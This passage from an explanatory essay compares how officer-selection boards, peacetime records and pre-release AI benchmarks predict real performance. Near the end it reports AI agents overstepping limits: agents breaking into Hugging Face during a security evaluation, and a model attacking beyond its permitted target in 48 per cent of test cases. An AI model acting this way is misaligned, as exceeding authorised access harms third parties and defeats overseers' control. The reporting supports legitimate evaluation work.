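Every officer in the table had passed the board, and this range restriction makes the board look worse than it was. If the board passed the top half of candidates, the 0.30 would correspond to about 0.46 in the whole pool, close to Sandhurst's 0.53. But the 0.11 would rise only to 0.18, still far below 0.38. Clarke's sample also included only officers who were still serving, which removed more of the weak or unhappy ones and affected both sets of grades.

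Sandhurst also had the advantages of grading cadets later, when they were older and closer to the job, and of teaching the qualities it graded. Shared taste may have inflated the correlation, as it may have in the American cadet studies, but it would have done the same for the board's grade, because regular officers sat on the board.

So the comparison is good evidence that long observation picked up something the board missed, but it does not separate the effect of time from the effects of training and shared taste. It also cannot show that the Army could have done without the board, because everyone who reached Sandhurst had passed it. The board's task was to identify people who could lead a platoon after training, and it did not claim to forecast careers. Dobson's own study in the 1980s found little direct evidence that it did even the narrower task, though the board's grades were moderately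 related to training and early regimental reports.

The Army sensibly combined both methods, using longer observation for candidates the short test had left it unsure about. From 1977 the board sent young candidates it thought immature to Rowallan Company, a preparatory course that assessed them almost continuously. Between 1977 and 1981 about 69 per cent of them went on to the standard course at Sandhurst, where 25 per cent finished above average, against 27 per cent of cadets generally. Either the extra course sorted the doubtful cases better than the board could, or it improved them.

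### Spies, Israeli recruits and a revised average

Other services reached similar results. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, tested recruits for three days on an estate outside Washington, using group problems, a stressful interrogation and invented identities that recruits had to keep up throughout. *Assessment of Men* (1948) compares the staff's ratings with several kinds of appraisal of the same people's work overseas. The correlations ran from near zero to about 0.5, and a one-day version did about as well as the three-day one.

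In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he and a colleague watched groups of eight attempt a version of the British leaderless task, in which they had to get themselves and a log over a wall. The two felt sure they could see who would lead. Reports from the officer school showed that their forecasts were little better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group. Kahneman then redesigned the interview for combat recruits so that interviewers had to ask factual questions about a recruit's past life and score six traits one at a time. The sum of the six scores predicted performance considerably better than interviewers' overall impressions had under the old method. So did an overall impression formed only after finishing the six scores.

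Civilian employers have since used assessment centres on a large scale, and Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022) revised the estimates of how well these and other methods predict job performance. They argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction, the same problem that makes Vernon and Parry's 0.35 doubtful. Their estimate for assessment centres is 0.29, down from 0.37 in the standard 1998 review. The estimate for general intelligence tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest estimate, 0.42. Assessment centres are therefore near the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range, about where Reeve had put the War Office boards after the war, and about the same as the American training scores that summarise years at university.

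### Four days at Fort Knox

The US Army tried the method on lieutenant colonels with up to twenty years' service. *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (Spain, 2020) describes the resulting Battalion Commander Assessment Program. Spain, a West Point professor, advised the task force that designed the program and moderated one of its interview panels. In January and February 2020, some 750 officers whom a board had already recommended from their files came to Fort Knox for four days. They took fitness, cognitive and personality tests, wrote an argumentative essay, talked to a psychologist and worked through an outdoor obstacle course in teams.

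On the last day, each candidate had a half-hour interview with a panel behind a black curtain. Three generals and two colonels voted. A sergeant major, a senior psychologist and a moderator advised but had no vote. Panel members stepped aside if they recognised a candidate, and candidates could not mention the posts they had held. The moderator asked everyone the same opening questions, and candidates had to wait thirty seconds before answering so that quick talkers gained no advantage. Members practised on mock candidates first, then voted in secret using written standards. These rules address most of the problems with the British boards, where standards had varied from place to place and a single psychiatrist could change the result.

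The curtain also kept out personal knowledge of the candidate, which apparently helped British admirals choose good captains. The Army let some of it back in through a ten-minute survey of each candidate's former peers and subordinates, whose main question was whether the officer should command a battalion. More than 65 per cent replied, while Army surveys usually get under 15 per cent. The survey mattered because exercises show maximum performance, what people can do when they try hard and know that someone is watching. An officer can be patient for four days of testing, but subordinates see typical performance, how the officer behaves on ordinary days.

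The Modern War Institute reports that in the Army's 2019 trial of the programme, the 23 infantry and armour alternates who attended moved an average of eight places, up or down, from their original ranking. Its article presents this as a sign that the method would change who got command. However, a random shuffle would produce roughly the same result. The expected average move in a randomly reordered list of n names is (n² − 1) / 3n places, which is 7.7 for 23 names. If the places refer to a list of that length, the new ranking had almost nothing to do with the old one. The alternates all had similar files, so their original order may never have meant much. But the pilot cannot show whether the four days revealed real differences between the officers or replaced one nearly arbitrary order with another.

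The first full run raises the same doubt on a larger scale. Spain reports that 150 of the 436 officers the Army chose would have missed out on their files alone. If the Army had used files alone to pick 436 of the same 750 people, a random draw of that size would have included about 183 officers whom it would have passed over. The actual list was therefore closer to a random draw than to a list based on files alone, even though the final score included the file rating. Panels also judged 25 officers not ready for command who would have received one under the old system, many of them because of strong and consistent evidence of toxic behaviour. This is the programme's most persuasive result, and it rests partly on what people who had worked with those officers said about them, which promotion files don't include.

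Spain wrote before the first of these officers had taken command, so the article could not report how they performed. It did report that 96 per cent of the candidates and 95 per cent of the panel members thought the new method better. The British boards were popular too. In the 1970s, 95 per cent of a sample of candidates called the Regular Commissions Board fair, though the work's own review described research on whether the board predicted anything as the least advanced part. The Modern War Institute article favoured the programme but listed its validity as the basic risk and said the Army still had to find better ways of testing character. The run cost $2.5 million in travel, supplies and equipment, or about $3,300 a candidate, not counting anyone's time.

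### Cancellation, and a test for colonels

The Army extended the programme to colonels and sergeants major and renamed it the Command Assessment Program. One autumn round at Fort Knox assessed nearly 2,000 people, according to the U.S. Army's *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date*. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth made the programme permanent in January 2025. Military.com's *In Her Final Days in Office, Army Secretary Formally Establishes Service's Command* (2025) reports that her directive gave the secretary direct approval of how much weight communication, fitness, strategic potential and leadership would carry. The Army also ordered a review of demographic trends in selection before and after the programme began, and of the programme's effect on whether officers stayed, according to the U.S. Army's *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program*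 (2025).

Within months, Wormuth's successor under the new administration, Daniel Driscoll, withdrew the programme's official status and then cancelled it. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* reports that the Army went back to boards that read files, and that it said earlier assessment results would not count. Officials gave no detailed reason beyond a June 2025 Pentagon memo that had ordered a review of how the services evaluate and select officers.

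Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the program's end with "Good riddance" and said that promotions would rest only on merit and performance, according to Fox News' *Hegseth details Trump admin's cartel crackdown, strike on drug boat in Caribbean*. Critics objected to the weight the program gave to peers' opinions and behavioural analysis, and to its measures against bias towards minorities. Some officers complained about the timing. Byerly (2025), in *The Command Assessment Program Decoded*, recalls colleagues who had spent more than sixteen years following what they took to be the rules for winning a command, then faced a new standard at the last moment.

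Others pointed to the officers who declined to take part. Task & Purpose reports that 54 per cent of eligible officers did so in the battalion programme in 2024, up from an average of about 40 per cent since 2019. An Army survey found that most who declined to compete for command gave personal and family reasons, such as being near retirement. Without a figure from before the programme, it is hard to tell whether the assessment itself drove people off.

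Defenders of the Command Assessment Program argued that personnel files leave out important information. A former officer who had taken part in three rounds told Task & Purpose that a senior rater's comments average about 110 characters and that boards generally read five of them, or "the equivalent of two tweets". The same officer said that anonymous comments had often exposed bullies, and that readers could tell one person with a grudge from many people describing the same extreme behaviour. CNAS's *Defending the Army's Command Assessment Program* (2025) stresses that the programme began under the first Trump administration. It argues that a strong record is only the entry requirement, because the Army produces more officers with good records than it has commands to fill, and must still find out which of them are trusted by superiors but abuse subordinates. The programme had also proved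 hard to get round. In 2024 the Army removed General Charles Hamilton, the head of its Materiel Command, after investigators found that he had tried to push a subordinate into battalion command in spite of it.

Neither set of arguments shows whether the programme chose better commanders. The Army could have investigated this by comparing units led by officers selected only because of the assessment with units led by officers who would have been selected anyway. The measures could have included discipline, retention and soldiers' surveys, as well as the commanders' evaluation reports.

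Within a year the Pentagon began planning another test, this time for colonels and Navy captains competing for their first star. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon creates 'Joint Warfighting Evaluation' for general and admiral promotions* describes a memo of 28 May 2026 that called for a standard way to assess officers' analysis, communication and decisions. Stuart Scheller, the former Marine officer who leads the work, had argued that selection needs "objective markers". Hegseth announced the evaluation on 22 September 2026 and said commanders should owe their posts to "proven competence, not paper credential", according to Anews' *Pentagon chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026).

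The Pentagon's new evaluation for officers seeking a first star is much shorter than the programme the Army had dropped. According to Military Times' *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026), the Army plans a remote written test and a digital wargame for about 900 colonels, and the Air Force plans a two-hour analysis and a one-hour simulation for about 1,330. About 308 Navy captains will travel to the Naval War College for a written paper and a wargame of two to three hours. The Marine Corps plans eight hours on an AI-enabled platform. The figures come from internal documents that Fox News obtained, and the Pentagon had not confirmed them on the day of the announcement. None of the formats that the press has described includes input from the candidates' subordinates.

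Scheller told Fox News that performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion and that the test would add one more piece of information. The first officers will take it between February and June 2027, before promotion boards meet from July to September. The Pentagon plans to study the first results before deciding how much the test will count. It would learn the most by withholding the scores from the first boards and comparing them years later with how the new generals performed. If the boards see the scores from the start, the scores will affect who becomes a general, and therefore whose performance as a general can be compared with their scores.

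## Why did commanders promoted in peacetime fail when war began?

Most commanders removed in the first months of a war had won their posts with good records, but those records came from peacetime work such as training troops, running a headquarters and doing well in exercises. War required qualities that this work rarely tested and sometimes discouraged. Well-known examples include removals in the French army in 1914, the US Army between 1940 and 1943, the American submarine force in 1942 and the Israeli army in 1973. Some removals were undeserved, and most of the replacements had risen through the same system, which suggests that the records held some useful information.

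### French generals in 1914

General Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, began replacing his generals within weeks of the German invasion. History of War's *Joseph Joffre, 1852-1931* counts 34 division, seven corps and three army commanders replaced before the battle of the Marne in early September 1914. An online encyclopedia, Knowledge (XXG), gives higher figures of 38 division and ten corps commanders. The Irish Times' *Profile* puts the total at 162 generals in the first five months of the war. The army needed about 160 generals and 260 brigadiers in 1914, or about 420 in all, according to a review of André Bourachot's book *Marshal Joffre*. If the 162 and the 420 cover the same ranks, which is uncertain, Joffre removed nearly two in five.

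France had last fought a European war in 1870–71. Charles Lanrezac, who led the Fifth Army in August 1914, was a cadet in 1870 and had to leave the academy early because of the war, according to 1914-1918-online's *Lanrezac, Charles Louis Marie* (2017). Generals of his age had built their records in colonial campaigns, garrisons, staffs and ministries. Joffre made his name as an engineer, building the defences of a naval base in Madagascar. He later served as director of engineers and commanded a division and then a corps in peacetime. In wartime the army drew its chief commanders from the Supreme War Council, which EBSCO describes as a peacetime advisory board to the minister of war.

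In August 1914 these commanders had to hold large formations together during a long retreat, then turn and attack. No peacetime post had resembled this. Some of their records also reflected things other than military ability, since History of War describes the men Joffre removed as elderly political appointees. Joffre needed about a month of fighting to judge them.

### An army that hardly ever removed anyone

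Until 1940 the US Army promoted officers below the rank of general by seniority, so an officer's rank mainly showed how long he had served. It also removed so few officers that a clean record was little evidence of ability. According to *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*, a chapter by Mark Watson in the Army's official history, the Army removed only 37 Regular officers as unfit between 1936 and 1940, out of a corps of about 14,000. The procedure involved five boards, the Secretary of War and the president. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, told Congress that a single case took between six months and a year and a half. He added that in normal peacetime the Army could carry weak officers "without fatal consequences".

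Marshall persuaded Congress in 1941 to let one board, led by the former chief of staff Malin Craig, recommend removals. The Army told the board to judge each officer's current worth and not to let a long, successful career offset a recent failure. Between June and November that year, the Army removed 195 Regular officers, including 148 colonels and lieutenant colonels. That was more than five times the total for the previous five years, but only 1.3 per cent of Regular officers.

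Age and stamina were Marshall's main concern. He had seen 27 American divisions in battle in the First World War, and he told a House committee that more field officers had lost their posts for physical reasons than for any other. An officer could run a garrison competently for years without anyone learning how he would cope with a week of little sleep.

The Army used efficiency ratings, the forerunners of today's evaluation reports, to judge generals. Rawson (2011) explains in *The Divisional Commander in the U.S. Army in World War II* that superiors scored officers twice a year, and that an average of the last ten scores helped decide who was put forward for promotion. General Lesley McNair, who trained the ground forces, distrusted the ratings in the National Guard, the part-time state forces, because he thought its officers were protecting friends. The large manoeuvres of autumn 1941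 gave the Army another chance to assess officers, and it gave ratings from them double weight.

By the end of 1942 the Army had relieved or reassigned 20 of the 27 division commanders who took part in the manoeuvres. Rawson counts all 20 as unsuitable, but the figure, which comes from the historian Christopher Gabel, includes men who moved to new commands, some of them on promotion. George Patton, for example, went from a division to a corps in January 1942. The manoeuvres may also have had less influence on who got commands than it seems. According to Carlson's *'The Marshall System' in World War II, Myth and Reality* (2020), Gabel thought that Marshall had almost certainly picked his key commanders beforehand.

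Some of McNair's October 1941 judgments of officers proved right and others wrong, and he warned that he was making "no positive prophecies". He wrote of General Milton Reckord, who commanded a National Guard division, "Good administrator but should go", and Reckord later ran an administrative region at home. He thought Patton would probably rise no higher than division command, but Patton later led two armies in Europe. He also had high hopes of Lloyd Fredendall.

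### Fredendall in Tunisia

Fredendall impressed McNair in September 1941 because he wanted to replace all three division commanders in the corps he had just taken over, when other corps commanders were reluctant to remove anyone. He was also an excellent trainer of troops, according to Defense Media Network's *Command Failure Lloyd Fredendall and the Battle of Kasserine Pass*, and Marshall called him "one of the best". He commanded the American landings at Oran in Algeria in November 1942, and on the 12th Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, wrote to Marshall that his earlier doubts about Fredendall had been completely unfounded.

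By February 1943 Fredendall's corps was defending a wide front in Tunisia. He placed his headquarters at least seventy miles behind it and had a battalion of engineers blast bombproof tunnels into the side of a ravine. He never visited the front, positioned units from a map, and sent orders to units as small as companies. He used improvised slang on the radio to confuse German listeners, but it also confused his subordinates. The Germans attacked on 14 February, and the fighting led to the American defeat at Kasserine Pass. On 20 February Eisenhower sent General Ernest Harmon to help. Fredendall went to bed after handing Harmon a note authorising him to take charge.

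After inspecting the corps for Eisenhower, Omar Bradley told him in early March that every division commander had lost confidence in Fredendall, according to Defense Media Network's *Turning Things Around Patton Takes Over II Corps*. Patton replaced Fredendall less than four months after Eisenhower's letter of praise. In *The United States 1st Armored Division and Mission Command*, an Army monograph, Kim argues that Fredendall and the corps's armoured division had failed to build mutual trust, the condition mission command depends on most, before the fighting began.

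Fredendall had already succeeded in war, at Oran, but that operation was short and prepared in advance. In Tunisia he had to fight a long defence with scattered units, beside French and British allies he disliked. Nothing in his earlier career seems to have tested whether he would visit the front to see conditions for himself, or how he would behave when he was losing.

Eisenhower met the same problem in Italy, and in September 1943 he decided to relieve Ernest Dawley, another corps commander. In a letter to Marshall, which Carlson quotes, he called Dawley "earnest, faithful and well informed" but explained that he became extremely nervous and indecisive in battle. A peacetime superior could see good qualities like these every day.

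Marshall had already begun to discount peacetime records. In October 1942 McNair suggested promoting the next 602 officers largely on their efficiency ratings. Rawson recounts that Marshall rejected the idea and wrote that officers in the African campaign would learn more in a few months than in years of peacetime training. He wanted to promote officers who had led troops successfully in combat.

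### Submarine captains who had learned to hide

The US Navy's submarine captains had a different problem, because prewar exercises had trained them to put avoiding detection first. Large numbers of aircraft took part in those exercises, which convinced the Navy that aircraft could easily find submarines. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, reports that the commander of the Asiatic squadron threatened to relieve any captain whose periscope was seen. After Pearl Harbor, the same captains had to hunt Japanese ships and attack them even when warships were escorting them.

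Slow promotion in peacetime also meant that many captains were over 40 when the war started, and some soon wore out from lack of sleep, exercise and comfort, according to the Naval Submarine League. Small budgets had given captains few kinds of operations to learn from.

The usual figure for the resulting failures comes from Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), which says that the Navy relieved about 40 of 135 captains in 1942, mostly for lack of results. Junge checked the patrol records for *The First Skipper Problem* and could confirm only 29 of 131, or 22 per cent. Ten of the 29 left for reasons of physical or mental health, three because of bad planning or bad luck, and two for unknown reasons. The Navy relieved the other 14, about one in nine of the 131 captains, for poor patrols.

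The health cases are the clearest examples of what peacetime command had not tested. Joseph Callaghan had commanded the *Porpoise* for two and a half years when he took her on her first war patrol in December 1941. He returned in January exhausted, blamed his condition for a missed shot, and immediately lost his command. He later told Blair that he had everything a wartime captain needed except stamina.

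Morton Mumma was known for strict discipline when the Navy picked him to command the *Sailfish*, a submarine with a bad reputation that had sunk before the war under another name. On 13 December 1941, he fired at two destroyers, which then dropped almost two dozen depth charges on the boat. Blair writes that Mumma "went to pieces" and handed the boat to his second in command. Junge doubts this account is fair, because the Navy gave Mumma its second-highest award for valour and later put him in charge of torpedo boats in the southwest Pacific, where he served with distinction.

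Donald McGregor fits the story of excessive caution more closely. The Navy relieved him from the *Gar* in November 1942 after two patrols without an attack, but then gave him the *Seahorse*. His second in command there, Slade Cutter, urged him to attack, but McGregor repeatedly refused. He believed that any escort with sonar would find and sink them, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Confidence in Our Team*. The exercises had taught him nearly the same thing. The Navy replaced him after one patrol and gave the boat to Cutter.

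A good captain could also do badly by peacetime standards. In 1942 a division commander relieved Dudley Morton from the *Dolphin*, calling the boat filthy and Morton incompetent to fix it. A more senior officer who knew Morton, mainly from Naval Academy football, helped him get another command. In four patrols on the *Wahoo*, Morton sank enough ships to rank third in the post-war tallies. The *Dolphin*'s condition was reasonable to inspect, but it was little evidence of how Morton would attack.

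### Gonen in Sinai

Shmuel Gonen's case is the strongest evidence that even a record earned in war can be a poor guide to how an officer will do in a later command. In 1967 he commanded an Israeli tank brigade that broke through the Egyptian defences in northern Sinai, and the Los Angeles Times' *Shemuel Gonen; Israeli War Hero, Later Disgraced* dates his fame to that victory. In 1973 the army gave him Southern Command, which covered the whole front with Egypt. He took over from Ariel Sharon shortly before Egypt attacked on 6 October.

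By 10 October Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, was in charge of the front. According to the Times of Israel's *The general killed slowly by the Yom Kippur War*, he had effectively replaced Gonen, though Gonen formally kept a post. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war, later found that Gonen had not properly carried out his duty.

A brigade commander is close to the fighting and can correct a mistake with a spoken order. The head of a regional command has to decide which division gets reinforcements, using late and incomplete reports, and must also get other generals to cooperate, which a brigade commander does not. One of Gonen's generals was his predecessor, Sharon, who had returned to lead a division under him. On the second day of the war Sharon told Gonen that his attack orders were a disastrous mistake, and Gonen shouted that he would dismiss him. Two days later,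 after an attack by Sharon's division failed, Gonen asked the chief of staff to remove him, according to INSS's *The “War of the Generals” after the Yom Kippur War*.

The journalist Uri Avnery, interviewed for Web of Stories, thought that Southern Command was a strategic job beyond Gonen's abilities, and that Gonen got it because he had reached the Suez Canal in the previous war. He added that Gonen had not had time to learn the area or the balance of forces. The defence minister seems to have drawn a similar distinction between strategic and field command. JTA's *Gonen Resigns from the Army* reports that after the commission judged Gonen unfit for a regional command, the minister offered him a field command instead. Gonen refused because accepting would have implied that the commission was right.

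The conditions had changed as well. Gonen had led an attack in 1967, but in 1973 the Egyptians surprised his unprepared defence. The case doesn't show how much of the failure came from the larger job and how much from a surprise that would have damaged anyone's reputation. The offer of a field command is the best evidence that the level of command mattered.

### Scapegoats, faulty torpedoes and luck

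A dismissal reflects a superior's opinion, and superiors had reasons other than incompetence for replacing officers. Lanrezac had a reputation as one of the best French generals. According to 1914-1918-online, Joffre replaced him because he got on badly with Sir John French, the British commander, and had opposed Joffre. The decision was partly justified, since cooperating with an ally was part of Lanrezac's job, but Joffre was also judging a general with whom he had quarrelled.

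Submarine captains also had bad equipment. According to HistoryNet, many of their torpedoes exploded early, failed to explode or missed for no visible reason during the first year of the war. The captains did not yet know that the torpedoes were faulty. Blair himself put the main blame for 1942 on the admirals' failure of imagination and a smaller part on the captains.

Results from so few patrols also depended heavily on luck. Junge counts almost 200 patrols in the first year, of which 76 produced no attack and 64 sank at least one ship. If every captain had been equally good, with the same chances of attacking and of sinking a ship on each patrol, about one in seven would still have gone two patrols running without an attack (0.38² is 0.14), and nearly half would have gone two patrols without sinking anything. The admirals who relieved captains for poor patrols had the same difficulty telling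 luck from skill as the Royal Navy admirals in Voth and Xu's model.

In 1942, three patrols made ten or more attacks each, and together they sank 13 ships in 35 attacks. In 1944, eleven such patrols sank 65 ships in 120 attacks, which raised the rate from about 37 to 54 ships per hundred attacks. Junge thinks relieving captains did little to change the odds. But his figures can't show whether bolder captains made the difference, because the Navy's captains, weapons and tactics all changed over those two years.

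Fredendall is harder to excuse, but he was not solely responsible for the defeat in Tunisia. The Allied command there was fragmented, and the French corps was badly equipped. Eisenhower toured the positions and heard his commanders' worries about them a few hours before the Germans struck, but did not order the scattered armour to concentrate.

Gonen always maintained that the Agranat Commission had made him a scapegoat. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not attack until its air force could take on Israel's, and officers had set aside a lieutenant's reports of war preparations. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* records that ministers discussed the commission's failure to examine the responsibility of the prime minister and the defence minister. JTA's *General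 Attacks Agranat Panel Members* reports that Gonen also attacked two former chiefs of staff on the commission, saying that they were two decades out of date and did not understand the war. He was accusing them of the same fault as peacetime generals, whose experience came from the wrong conditions.

Superiors also made the opposite error of keeping commanders who performed badly. Carlson argues that Marshall and Eisenhower left Mark Clark, Courtney Hodges and Bradley in command of armies and army groups after serious mistakes, partly because of personal connections. Historians disagree about all three commanders. If Carlson is even partly right, the number of dismissals can understate failure among commanders with powerful friends and overstate it among those without them.

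### What the successors' records were worth

Replacing a commander does little good unless the army can find a better one, and armies chose replacements from officers whom the same schools and superiors had rated. Joffre, for example, promoted Ferdinand Foch, Louis Franchet d'Espèrey, Philippe Pétain and Robert Nivelle. He knew some of them personally and could see how they fought in August, so their promotions don't show that the pre-war files alone identified good commanders. Nivelle's rise also repeated the problem of promoting officers to larger jobs. He replaced Joffre as commander-in-chief in late 1916, and his major offensive failed the following spring.

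The American evidence is more systematic. McNair suggested all but two of the 140 men who commanded divisions in combat during the war. Rawson followed the 20 who took divisions into the fighting in Normandy and found that their superiors removed four of them, along with one replacement. He claims a 75 per cent success rate for efficiency ratings and networking. The figure rests largely on whether superiors kept the commanders, so it has the weakness that Carlson describes. Nobody knows how officers with lower ratings would have done. By 1944 most of the men had also been through manoeuvres and long wartime training, which removed weak commanders before they could fail in battle.

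Peacetime records still seem to have been of some use in identifying wartime commanders. McNair put Eisenhower, Bradley and two other senior American commanders of the Normandy landings on a list of 24 promising officers in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war. Marshall then used his power over promotions to advance them, which may have helped the forecast come true.

Many of the men the Navy removed also did well elsewhere. Of the 14 captains it relieved for poor patrols, five commanded submarines again. The Navy replaced Marvin Kennedy with Morton on the *Wahoo* because Kennedy was not aggressive enough, but Kennedy later won a medal for gallantry in command of a destroyer. Over the war the Navy clearly relieved only 60 of more than 700 submarine captains, and 25 of those 60 commanded a submarine or a surface ship again. Their earlier records were a good guide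 to whether they were capable naval officers, but a less reliable guide to whether a particular officer should command a submarine in 1942.

### Evidence from other conditions

An officer's career predicts future performance to the extent that the future resembles the career. In a simplified case, suppose that performance in war depends partly on qualities that peacetime work reveals and partly on unrelated qualities, such as steadiness under fire, that it never reveals. If the hidden qualities account for half of the variation between commanders in war, even a record that measured the other qualities perfectly would correlate with wartime performance at only √½, or 0.71. The table applies this calculation to the earlier example of ten independent reports, whose average correlated with an officer's true quality at 0.88.

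| Share of wartime performance that peacetime cannot show | Correlation, perfect record | Correlation, ten reports | Of 100 officers in the top half on ten reports, number in the top half in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 84 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.62 | 71 |
| Three quarters | 0.50 | 0.44 | 64 |

More reports from the same kind of post would help little, just as more ratings help little when all raters share a bias. Another ten would raise the 0.62 only to 0.66. The shares in the table are invented, and no historian has measured the true ones.

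If superiors mark officers down for a quality war requires, as the submarine squadrons did with boldness, officers with better files may have less of that quality. The officer with the best file may then be a poorer choice for war than one with an average file. Collecting more reports makes the problem worse, because it identifies the cautious officers more reliably.

The remedy depends on the cause. If exercises reward the wrong behaviour, the army can change them. If the next post is a different job, the army can try officers out at that level, as the modern US Army partly does through staff posts and training centres, and give less weight to their success one level down. Endurance and nerve are harder to judge in advance. Hard training can reveal some officers who lack them, and Marshall planned to put officers to "the severest tests which I can devise", but an exercise cannot reproduce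 the fear of a depth-charge attack.

Armies have dealt with the remaining failures by replacing commanders quickly. Replacement took from four days for Gonen to nearly four months for Fredendall, and faster was not always better. *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection* reports that when a regimental commander asked in early 1941 for a quick way to discharge unsuitable reserve officers, the General Staff replied that every officer should have at least three months to prove himself. That rule protects officers from dismissal over a run of bad luck, but in war, units suffer when a weak commander is given the extra time.

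An officer's career is therefore only partly evidence from comparable situations. That evidence is strongest when the officer moves to a similar post under similar conditions, and weakest at the start of a war or on promotion to a much larger command. AI agents face a similar gap between test conditions and customers' own systems. Developers can repeat a test as often as they like, but if it rewards the wrong behaviour, as the submarine exercises did, a higher-scoring agent may be worse.

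## What do tests before release say about an AI agent's competence in use?

Tests before release show fairly well whether an agent can complete well-defined tasks in the set-up the testers chose. They predict its performance less well in ordinary work, where instructions are vague, the software around the model differs and a person judges the result. In the few studies that compare test results with ordinary work, experts either rejected much of the work that had passed automatic checks or found that agents did the technical part well but chose poor methods.

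### How testers produce a score

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a repair. Tests that the agent never sees then check the repair. Some fail on the original code and pass if the repair works, and others check that the repair has broken nothing else. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

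METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead reports an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent tries each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. METR checks the runs for cheating, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

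A simple curve of this kind is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the agent would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 90 per cent of tasks lasting an hour and three quarters, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of under ten minutes. Anyone deciding how much to delegate needs to know which task lengths the agent handles reliably. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

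The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely delegate them.

METR compares agents with people who, like new employees, have no background knowledge of the project. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do what an experienced professional does in a day. METR is also running short of difficult tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but in a progress report the next month it described the enlarged set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Since May, it has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

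Adversarial testers look for failures that a benchmark would miss, and a developer can turn a failure into a repeatable test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then turned this failure into a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in production, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

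Outside evaluators such as METR let buyers check the developer's own figures, but they cannot test everything in time. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. In the summer of 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published result.

### Strong on a thirty-hour task, weak on a ten-second one

An officer who has commanded a company well can almost certainly run a platoon, because the larger job includes most of the smaller one. AI agents are less predictable. In the defence publication War on the Rocks, a writer who has led US military cyber missions describes METR's detailed results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In all six attempts, the model solved a robotics task that takes an expert 30 hours. It also failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. It did well at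 writing software exploits, but failed a code-breaking challenge that no model in METR's tests has solved.

The writer proposes treating such results as a "qualification record" to be read task by task, much as the Army certifies units for particular missions. This would be more informative than the time horizon. However, two failures on one very short task may be due to a badly worded instruction. METR has changed or removed tasks because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat. The record would also cover only the tasks included in the tests.

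One model can also score very differently on benchmarks in the same field. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on the security benchmark ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on another, ExploitGym, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A buyer who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had mastered the subject.

### One model, two memories

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can see and remember. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games, and the agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with them.

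The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

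| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the second harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the first with maximum effort. The difference in memory therefore helped more than raising reasoning effort to the maximum.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game from the beginning. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from high scores and sells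 the interface that produced them, but ARC Prize's later results support its explanation.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers' models on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, and TNW's own coverage, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

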